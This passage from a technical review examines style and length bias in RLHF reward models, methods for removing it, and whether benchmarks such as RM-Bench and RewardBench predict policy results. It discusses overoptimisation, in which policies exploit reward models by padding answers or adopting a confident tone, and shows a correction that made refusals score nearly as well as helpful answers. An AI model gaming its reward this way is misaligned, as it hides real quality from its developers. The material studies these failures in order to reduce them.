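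*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a stronger manipulation to test LLM judges. In its formatting test, a language model adds equations and step headings to the wrong answer and reduces the correct answer to plain text. Changing both answers in opposite directions can expose a bias too weak to show when only one changes. But accuracy could then drop because the wrong answer became more appealing or because the correct one became worse, since a solution may be harder to follow without its equations and headings.

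## What happens when reward models are trained to resist style

Developers have responded to these findings by building reward models meant to resist style cues, and they often report RM-Bench's Hard accuracy as the sign of success. Higher Hard accuracy can reflect better error detection, less reliance on style, or the preference for plain answers described earlier.

Hard accuracy alone can't distinguish better error detection from less reliance on style. On the scale used earlier for RM-Bench, a reward model with a content effect of 0.54 and a style effect of 0.67 would have a Hard accuracy of about 45% and an Easy accuracy of 89%. Either raising the content effect or lowering the style effect by 0.21 would bring Hard accuracy to 53%. Easy accuracy, however, would rise to 92% with better error detection and fall to 84% with less reliance on style.

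### Curating millions of pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how the Skywork team improved the training data. They started with the first Skywork generation's preference dataset and ran eight rounds of labelling. In each round, they trained a reward model, tested it on human-labelled pairs, and searched a large pool for pairs similar to those it ranked wrongly or with low confidence. Language models then labelled these new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples in the prompt. This produced about a million pairs. The team then filtered tens of millions more automatically, using the trained reward models and LLM judges to decide which labels to trust.

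This process mainly makes the labels more accurate, because annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run before judging it. It doesn't specifically target length or Markdown. This fits the earlier estimate that better error detection explains more of these models' Hard accuracy than reduced reliance on style does.

The team's ablations, which remove or change one part of the process at a time, also suggest that careful checking matters more than the amount of data. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the initial reward model. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In another test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average from 71.0 to 71.4. When annotators had written guidelines and outside tools, their labels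 raised it to 74.2. These averages don't show how much each step reduced the style effect.

Curation did not remove every bias. Three of the resulting reward models became less accurate when a correct maths solution was padded.

### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues kept the existing pairs and changed how much each one counts. They started from the Gemma 2 9B baseline described earlier, sampled many slightly altered versions of it that still fitted the training data well, and recorded each version's loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench. If the versions with a lower loss on a certain training pair also tend to have a lower loss on Hard, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The researchers call this relationship a susceptibility:

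$$\chi_{ij} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L\big]$$

Here φᵢ is the loss on one part of RM-Bench, ℓⱼ the loss on training pair j, and L the average training loss. A negative value means that more weight on pair j should lower the benchmark loss. To get the weights, they chose a desired change in the benchmark losses, dμ, and solved for the smallest reweighting that should produce it:

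$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\chi^{+} d\mu\big)_j$$

χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities, and α sets the strength of the change. Their main target was (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard, which means a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on the other two. They deliberately aimed for worse results on Easy because a style preference helps there. A pair with weight 2 counts double, and a pair with weight 0 doesn't count. About 5% of pairs received a negative weight, and for these the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

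They then retrained the reward model on the weighted pairs. The table compares the main target with three alternatives: a milder version, a target that sets fifteen separate losses (Easy, Normal and Hard in each of five domains), and weights based only on length. Most figures are averages over five training runs, but the length-only row comes from a single run. The content and style effects are calculated from the accuracies.

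| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content effect | Style effect | Change on RewardBench 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.54 | 0.67 | |
| Three losses, main target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 0.50 | 0.23 | −1.4 |
| Three losses, milder target | 80.8 | 69.8 | 51.5 | 0.52 | 0.42 | −0.2 |
| Fifteen losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 0.56 | 0.43 | −4.3 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 0.43 | −0.34 | −9.4 |

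With the main target, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and overall accuracy barely changed. The style effect shrank by about two thirds, and the content effect fell from 0.54 to 0.50. The reward model therefore relies much less on style but is no better at detecting errors.

The length-only weights, which reversed the bias, also weakened error detection the most. Wang and colleagues did not optimize these weights, so a smaller length correction might do better.

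### What the average hides

The overall style effect of 0.23 combines very different results. The same calculation for each domain gives these style effects:

| Domain | Equal weights | Three losses, main target | Fifteen losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.70 |
| Maths | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Code | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Safety, harmless prompts | 0.56 | −0.59 | 0.29 |
| Safety, harmful prompts | 0.25 | −0.71 | 0.06 |

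The clearest success was in chat, where the main target removed the style effect and Normal accuracy rose slightly, from 73.2% to 74.3%. Nothing changed in code, but in safety the style preference reversed. On harmless prompts that sound alarming, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, so the reward model did little better than chance at picking an elaborate helpful answer over a plainer refusal. The figures for harmful prompts are less precise because the accuracies are close to 100%.

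Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and more than a quarter had their labels swapped. The reweighting had treated them as examples of length bias, although the helpful answers were better for reasons other than length. When they reset these weights to 1 and retrained, Easy accuracy on harmless prompts fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the overall gain on Hard remained.

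The fifteen-loss version avoided this problem because it set a separate target for each domain. It reduced the style effect in all five domains without reversing it, and raised overall RM-Bench accuracy from 66.9% to 68.6%, but its RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points. The milder three-loss target reduced the overall style effect by about the same amount with almost no drop on RewardBench 2, so reducing the style effect this far doesn't have to lower that score much.

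### When the benchmark becomes the target

RM-Bench could no longer serve as an independent test because its losses, computed with the correct labels, had determined the training weights. This is less serious than training on the test answers, since a reward model cannot learn the answer to each question from three or fifteen averages. But the weighting favours any change that narrows the gap between Easy and Hard on these 1,327 prompts, in the styles GPT-4o produced for them.

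RewardBench 2 was the main outside check, but Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing their targets and the strength of the reweighting. They acknowledge that this makes it a validation set rather than a fully held-out test. The drop in score on new data could be larger than the reported 1.4 points.

The fifteen-loss version's RM-Bench average rose while its RewardBench 2 score fell, which is consistent with the weights fitting RM-Bench too closely. Another possible cause is damage to the training data, because this version swapped the labels of 18% of pairs.

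*SteerRM* (2026), a rival method, reduces formatting bias by suppressing certain internal features of a reward model. According to figures that Wang and colleagues quote, it raised the Hard accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B by 9.2 points when the researchers identified those features from separately generated pairs, and by 13.2 points when they used pairs from RM-Bench itself. The four-point difference gives a rough idea of how much benchmark material can help, and may partly reflect a better match to the benchmark.

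Computing the weights on half of the RM-Bench prompts and testing them on the other half would show whether they overfit to particular questions. Checking whether they overfit to GPT-4o's way of rewriting answers would require style variants from other models or from people, because both halves contain GPT-4o's rewrites.

The weights carry over to related models. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points on Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, so the weights probably depend on the model family as well as the data.

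### Changing a reward model when it scores

Other methods correct the scores of a reward model that has already been trained. SteerRM uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. While the reward model processes an answer, SteerRM suppresses features that respond to Markdown. With features identified from independent pairs, the best result among six reward models was a gain of 10.3 points on Hard, with losses of 5.5 on Easy and 0.2 on Normal. SteerRM requires no retraining, whereas Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors to estimate the susceptibilities.

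Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, change the activity of individual neurons in a reward model. They measure how strongly each neuron's activity correlates with five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt's wording, exclamation marks and bold type. When the model scores an answer, they set each of the most strongly correlated neurons, less than 2% of the total, to its median activity, so the score can no longer vary with those neurons.

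They compared this with two corrections for length alone: a fixed penalty per character and a local regression that estimates the effect of length and subtracts it. The last two columns are again calculated from the accuracies.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content effect | Style effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2B | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
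| | Regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| | Neuron edit | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| FsfairX, 7B | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| | Regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 0.65 | −0.30 |
| | Neuron edit | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

A large style effect inflates Easy accuracy, so Easy accuracy should fall when the effect is removed. Shinoda and colleagues count the lack of much decline as a point in favour of their neuron edit, but Easy accuracy held up mainly because the edit barely changed the style effect, which fell slightly in one model and rose slightly in the other. The simple length penalty reduced the style effect more in both models without weakening error detection. The regression almost eliminated the effect in GRM but reversed it in FsfairX, so a correction that suits one reward model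 can overcorrect another.

The neuron edit looked better when the reward models labelled data for DPO. Editing GRM raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of a Llama model trained on its labels from 37.5% to 41.9%, and the raw win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%. The length penalty raised the length-controlled rate further, to 44.5%, but lowered the raw rate to 40.2%. The edit may therefore change something useful that RM-Bench doesn't measure, although it brought no such gain when GRM labelled data for a Gemma model.

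BiasReducer, the method that Liu and colleagues tested on Arena-StyleConflict, edits only the last step of a reward model, where a list of weights w turns the hidden state into a score. For each attribute, such as length or confidence, they estimate a direction C in the hidden state that varies with it. They then reduce the weight on that direction:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

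With λ = 1, this has the same effect on the score as removing the direction from the hidden state, the method described earlier for verbosity and hedging. BiasReducer also chooses the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a set limit. It selects which attributes to correct in each new dataset using the answers and their scores, without the labels.

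Across five reward models, the version that combines several edits raised average accuracy on the Hard part of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8% and on JudgeBiasBench from 67.0% to 73.9%. Because JudgeBiasBench covers many cues besides length, the improvement there makes it less likely that a simple shift towards short answers explains all of the gains. But the main results include only the Hard part of RM-Bench, so it is unclear whether Easy accuracy fell too far.

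### Overcorrection and an adaptive remedy

Two corrections lowered accuracy on WebGPT in the tests by Bu and colleagues, and both treat length as irrelevant to every question. One balances the training pairs by length. The other, ODIN, trains separate outputs for quality and length, then discards the length output.

Bu and colleagues' own method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps both outputs and adds a third, which reads only the prompt and estimates how much length should matter:

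$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + g(x)\,l(x,y)$$

Here q is the quality score, l is the length score and g is the weight for this prompt. Training penalizes correlation between q and the number of tokens, and rewards correlation between l and the number of tokens. g can then be high for a request for a full explanation and low for a narrow factual question.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the chosen response is shorter | Accuracy when it is longer | Longer answer preferred |
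|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 35.8% | 80.6% | 74% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 62.8% | 55.7% | 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 61.0% | 54.9% | 48% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 53.5% | 69.5% | 60% |

The last column is an estimate from the published error rates, which imply that people chose the longer answer in about 59% of the test pairs. The ordinary reward model exaggerated this preference, the two earlier corrections removed it, and ALBM came close to reproducing it. Whether removing it counts as overcorrection depends on how many of those longer answers were really better, and the labels don't measure that.

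ALBM's advantage over the ordinary reward model is less consistent elsewhere. It was more accurate on another dialogue dataset (65.1% against 63.4%) but less accurate on technical questions (59.1% against 60.7%) and with both of the other base models tested. It remained more accurate than the two earlier corrections in all four comparisons.

Bu and colleagues also trained policies with PPO. The starting model's answers averaged 198 tokens. Training with the ordinary reward model raised the average to 261, while length-balanced data lowered it to 125. The average was 206 with ODIN and 228 with ALBM. GPT-4o then compared each policy with the one trained on the ordinary reward model. The ALBM policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, even though its answers were shorter, so a judge's preference for length cannot explain its lead. The length-balanced policy won 25% and lost 45%. Its answers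 were less than half as long, so it may have lost both because they left out useful content and because the judge preferred longer answers.

A linear length penalty can also overcorrect, because length bias is not always linear. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* found that scores rise steeply with length among short answers, then level off and sometimes fall. Suppose length adds one point to the score by 200 words and nothing after that. A penalty of half a point per 100 words cancels the bias at 200 words, but at 400 words it subtracts two points and leaves the score one point too low.

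### Telling a removed bias from a shifted one

Lower accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better can be a sign that these corrections work. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* interprets such a fall as the loss of a shortcut, favoring longer answers, rather than of the ability to judge quality. The chosen response was longer in 58% of its test pairs, so this shortcut also raises overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues' chat results support this interpretation, because Easy accuracy fell by 25 points while Normal accuracy held up.

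Their safety results, however, support the view that a correction can replace one bias with another. Lamparth and colleagues' penalty on long answers also supports this view, since it made a policy's answers shorter but more confident in tone. Accuracy on ordinary pairs may not reveal either change.

Comparing the reward model before and after the correction on several tests would help to separate the possibilities:

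| Test | Bias removed | Overcorrected | Moved to another cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and Hard accuracy in each domain | Similar | Hard is higher | Similar |
| Adding useful detail to an answer | Score rises | Score rises too little or falls | Score rises |
| Padding a complete answer | Little change | Score falls sharply | Little change |
| Adding confidence or flattery | No more effect than before | No more effect than before | More effect than before |

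Normal accuracy has to hold steady as well, and the test pairs should play no part in designing the correction or choosing its strength.

Researchers have to choose the cues in the last row in advance, but a policy in training may find one that nobody thought to test. Liu and colleagues therefore also used an edited reward model for best-of-N sampling and for training policies with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the resulting answers to be less padded and less sycophantic than those produced using the unedited model, with similar quality. This is better evidence than a higher Hard score that the bias hasn't just shifted, although it depends on one judge and covers only the traits the judge was asked to rate.

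## Whether benchmark scores predict results in use

Developers consult benchmarks so that they don't have to train a policy with every candidate reward model. This saves work only if reward models with higher scores select better answers or train better policies. Researchers test this by using a set of reward models in best-of-N sampling, PPO or DPO, and correlating the quality of the results with the benchmark scores. Benchmark scores have predicted best-of-N results much better than training results.

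### Choosing among finished answers

Malik and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, on best-of-16 sampling. They used Tülu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, to write 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets covering maths, code, reasoning, factual questions, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected one answer per prompt. The reward models' average results correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive domain, and the maths domain predicted results in both maths and code well. The Focus and Ties domains were less predictive, probably because none of the seven test sets tests those skills.

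The study's design favoured a high correlation because the reward models varied widely in quality, and it is easier to tell a poor reward model from a good one than to rank several good ones. Malik and colleagues publish results for 17 reward models, three of which they deliberately made worse by swapping labels in the training data. Among the other 14, the correlation calculated from their table is 0.65.

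The researchers also tried stronger language models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. These got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference, so the researchers used the weaker model. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies to a language model with plenty of room for improvement.

There is a theoretical reason to expect accuracy to matter for best-of-N sampling. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use, but that no such guarantee holds for training.

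### Training a policy with PPO

Malik and colleagues also used the 17 reward models in PPO, starting each run from Tülu 3 8B SFT. That model averaged 54.1 on nine test sets, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. The table groups the runs by the origin of the reward model.

| Reward model | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
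| Built from a Tülu model | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tülu, with swapped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tülu, trained only on Skywork's data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but PPO results differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on the benchmark. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy in PPO training.

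Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last two rows to a mismatch between the reward models' training and the PPO setup. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tülu models share a base model but were trained differently afterwards, and the Skywork data contain different prompts from those used in PPO. The gap remained when they repeated the Llama runs with a weaker KL penalty. But all 17 runs started from the same policy, so they don't show that the Llama-based reward models would do better with a Llama policy.

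The researchers advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on a model from their own policy's family, instead of using the published reward model.

Their table also gives each reward model's scores on RM-Bench and the first RewardBench. These are the correlations with PPO results, calculated from that table:

| Benchmark | All 17 reward models | Without the 3 spoiled ones | First group only (9) |
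|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.26 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 | −0.32 |

The positive correlations in the first column depend on the three spoiled reward models, especially one that scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2 and lowered the policy's average to 38.0. Without these three, the correlations turn negative because the mismatched reward models have high scores but poor results. The PPO results in the last column are so close together that the correlations there mean little. A developer can use any of the three benchmarks to detect a broken reward model, but in these runs the benchmarks did not help choose among sound ones.

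For each run, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint, a saved intermediate version of the policy. If a policy got worse later in training because it learned to exploit the reward model, the published result would not show it.

### RM-Bench's own validation

Liu and colleagues validated RM-Bench on a much smaller set of models. They took four reward models from the Tülu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 preference pairs from a different dataset, and the four policies trained against them with PPO. They compared the reward models' accuracies with the policies' results in maths, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench and 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench.

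The p-values are consistent with a sample of twelve points, one for each of four reward models in each of three subject areas. Even if these points were independent, the 95% confidence interval for RM-Bench's correlation of 0.55 would run from about −0.03 to 0.85, which includes RewardBench's 0.21. But each reward model and its policy supply three of the points, so they are not independent. If the three points from each reward model carried no more information than one, the p-value would be about 0.45. The abstract's claim that RM-Bench "strongly correlates" with policy performance overstates this result.

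Liu and colleagues calculated the correlation using Hard accuracy for maths and safety but Normal accuracy for code, on the grounds that language models write code in a fairly uniform style. The reason is plausible, but an analyst who can choose between measures is more likely to find a correlation. Two of the six test sets used to evaluate the policies, HumanEval+ and XSTest, also share source material with RM-Bench's prompts. All four reward models were weak, with overall RM-Bench accuracies between 52% and 60%, so the result provides little evidence about reward models that score above 90%.

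### Asking people to compare the policies

The test sets in these studies mostly check whether answers are correct, which is only part of what users want. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge policies trained using different reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top-scoring answer to each prompt with another chosen at random, then trained the same Llama model on these pairs with DPO. The nine resulting policies ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where users cast 12,190 votes among these policies and three unaltered Llama models.

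The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216 on Arena's scale, and the starting model scored 1178. A lead of 38 points corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, although the differences were within the margin of error. One of the four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the largest reward model in the study.

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), to see which measurements would have predicted this ranking. One part has 16,038 pairs of answers, each with a human vote. The other has 2,555 prompts from five test sets, including MATH, with 32 answers to each prompt and an automatic check of which answers are correct.

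Pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on the correctness pairs predicted them less well, and maths was the most informative of the five test sets. The researchers also used each reward model to rank the 20 language models that had written the answers, and compared this ranking with the one from human votes. Agreement between the two rankings was almost unrelated to the Arena scores. A reward model can rank language models correctly on average while misjudging many individual answers, and DPO learns from individual answers.

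Predictions improved slightly, from 0.77 to 0.80, when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area, but the figures are too uncertain to confirm this. With nine policies, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of metric and prompt type, so the best ones probably look better than they are.

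RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. This is limited evidence against the benchmark, because the researchers had selected reward models already near the top of RewardBench. Within such a narrow range, differences in score may reflect noise or tuning to the benchmark more than quality.

The study also used DPO on a single fixed batch of answers. With PPO, the policy keeps generating new answers and can find ones that the reward model overrates, so different metrics might predict success.

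### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers levels off or falls. Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to overoptimisation because it measures how often a reward model errs but not what its errors have in common.

Consider an invented policy. Half of its answers are right and of normal length, 40% are wrong and of normal length, and 10% are wrong and very long. A benchmark pairs right answers with wrong ones drawn from this mix, so the wrong answer is a long one in 20% of pairs. Two reward models both have an accuracy of 80%:

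- Model A makes random errors that have nothing to do with length.
- Model B ranks answers of normal length perfectly but scores every long answer above all the others, so all its errors favour long answers.

The table shows how often each model would select a right answer in best-of-N sampling. Model A's scores are assumed to contain normally distributed noise. Model B selects a right answer only if none of the N answers is long and at least one is right, which has probability 0.9ᴺ − 0.4ᴺ.

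| Answers sampled | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 65% | 77% | 90% |
| Model B | 50% | 65% | 63% | 19% |

With two answers, the task is the same as in the benchmark, so the models do equally well. With 16 answers, there is an 81% chance that at least one is long, and model B then picks a wrong answer. PPO would make this worse, because the policy would learn to write more long answers. A benchmark that separates pairs by length would show the difference, because model B scores 0% when the wrong answer is long and 100% otherwise.

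The damage depends on how often the long answers are wrong. If they were right as often as the others, and model B chose among them at random, it would still select a right answer about 64% of the time with N = 16.

Frick and colleagues observed a similar decline with real answers. One of their baselines, a "naive verbosity" model that apparently scores answers by length alone, had an accuracy of 46% on correctness pairs, close to chance. When it selected among answers by Llama 3 8B, an average of 44.8% of its selections were correct at the best number of samples and 31.7% with 32 samples. For Athene-RM-70B, the figures were 66.9% and 65.3%.

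### Overoptimisation in a controlled experiment

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts such losses. Nobody has access to a perfect measure of human preference, so they let one reward model stand in for it. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, swapping a different share of the training labels for each. Every model took a turn as the true standard while the other nine served as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They then measured how much of the possible gain each proxy achieved:

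$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here J is the average true score, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised with the proxy, and π* is the policy optimised with the true standard. A value of 1 means that π scores as well as π* on average, and a negative value means that π scores worse than π₀.

Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy still produced quite different results.

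To explain the difference, Wen and colleagues worked out what would happen if a proxy's score were the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The true score then rises by only a fraction of any increase in the proxy's score:

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

σᵣ² is the variance of the true scores, σ² the variance of the noise and a the proxy's accuracy. (Wen and colleagues solve the relation numerically, but it has this simple form.) At 60% accuracy, about 10% of an increase in score is real. At 75% it is half, and at 90% about 90%. Under these assumptions, two reward models with the same accuracy would be equally useful, and more optimisation would never make the answers worse on average.

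The experiment's results did not match this picture. When the true standard was the reward model trained on unaltered labels, the true score hardly ever fell as N increased in best-of-N sampling. When the standard was instead a model trained with 15% of its labels swapped, the true score eventually fell for nearly every proxy. Independent noise alone cannot cause a fall, which requires errors that become more common among the highest-scoring answers, as model B's do.

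The experiment may miss the biases that matter most here. All ten reward models came from the same language model and the same preference data, so they probably shared any preference for long answers. A policy that exploited this preference by padding its answers would raise both the true score and the proxy score, and the padding would appear as an improvement in the ratio. The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, so the policies could drift further from their starting point than they usually can in practice.

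### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still train a policy poorly. PPO and similar methods make an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below. Suppose a reward model with perfect accuracy gives a policy's usual answers 5.00, 5.01 and 5.02, and gives 1 or 9 to answers the policy almost never writes. The usual answers all score close to the average, so the policy gets almost no signal from them.

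Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own answers:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. In a simplified setting, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one.

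They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using the published reward model ArmoRM as the true standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers by other models. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which kept accuracy perfect but lowered the variance. They put all scores on a common scale and trained policies with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO.

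| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on Pythia's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Across the six reward models, the improvement in true reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance. Its correlation with accuracy on other models' answers, which ordinary benchmarks measure, was −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, because the compressed model had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge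 that accuracy may relate differently to improvement in other sets of reward models.

Early in training, some of the less accurate reward models improved the policy faster than ArmoRM did, even though ArmoRM's scores served as the true reward. This advantage faded with more training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Training with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given quality with less change to the policy. Low reward variance therefore slows training, while low accuracy limits how much training can improve the policy.

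Because variance depends on the policy's answers, no reward model is best for every policy. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with several small Pythia and Llama policies and four published reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The most effective reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best answers.

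Low reward variance might also explain why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models improved a Tülu policy so little. They don't report the variance, so this is a guess.

### Which answers to test on

Wen and colleagues found that testing a reward model on answers from the policy it will train, as these results suggest doing, doesn't reliably improve prediction on its own. When they built test pairs only from the answers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model they were optimising, the rank correlation between accuracy and results rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N sampling.

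The quality of the answers in each pair mattered more than which model had written them. The pairs that best predicted results for best-of-N sampling contained a middling answer and a poor one, while those that best predicted results for PPO contained a very good answer and a middling one. PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers, so it depends more on the reward model's ability to tell good answers apart. Many benchmark pairs contain an obvious failure, such as a reply to the wrong question, so they may predict results for best-of-N sampling better than for PPO.

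Using five answers per prompt instead of two also raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. This modestly supports formats such as RewardBench 2's best-of-four. But ranking five answers takes more work than ranking two, and when Wen and colleagues held the number of human comparisons constant, the benefit for PPO largely disappeared.

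### Whether length control or filtering improves prediction

Model B shows how a style-controlled benchmark could predict failures that plain accuracy does not. None of the five studies measures this benefit separately. Doing so would require scoring the same reward models with and without the control, then comparing how well each set of scores predicts the same policies' results.

Liu and colleagues compared each reward model's Hard accuracy in chat with its policy's results on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat test that they scored with and without a correction for length and Markdown. Policies trained with reward models that had higher Hard accuracy depended less on style. This is the most direct evidence that Hard accuracy measures something that carries over to the policy, but it comes from four policies, and the paper gives no correlation coefficient. With four policies, the two rankings would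 match perfectly by chance one time in 24. The style score is also confusing, because the paper describes it as the relative drop in performance under the correction, yet higher values are supposed to mean less bias.

A policy that depends less on style isn't necessarily one that people prefer. Five of the reward models in Frick and colleagues' experiment also appear in the RM-Bench results:

| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard accuracy | Policy's Arena score | Arena score with style control |
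|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 45.1% | 1204 | 1201 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 50.2% | 1200 | 1197 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 1176 | 1171 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 50.7% | 1173 | 1170 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 56.1% | 1172 | 1170 |

The reward model with the lowest Hard accuracy produced the most popular of these five policies, and the one with the highest produced the least popular. The order is nearly the same when Arena corrects the votes for length and Markdown, so voters' preference for long, formatted answers can't explain it. Five policies are too few to establish a negative relationship, especially as the last three are practically tied, but they don't support choosing a reward model by Hard accuracy alone.

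When Frick and colleagues corrected the votes for style, the best policy's lead over the starting model fell from 38 points to 32. The correlations with accuracy on human votes weakened slightly, while those with the correctness metrics did not change. The researchers suggest that correctness metrics may be more robust to style.

Malik and colleagues' table allows another indirect comparison. For the 14 reward models that they had not spoiled, these are the correlations between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results:

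| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 results |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.85 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.88 |

RM-Bench predicted these results better than the first RewardBench, which is consistent with style control helping. But both parts of PPE predicted them at least as well without matching answers for style. RM-Bench may also have benefited from sharing material with MATH and HumanEval, since the best-of-16 tests include MATH and HumanEval+. The correlations are based on 14 related reward models, and the intervals around them overlap widely.

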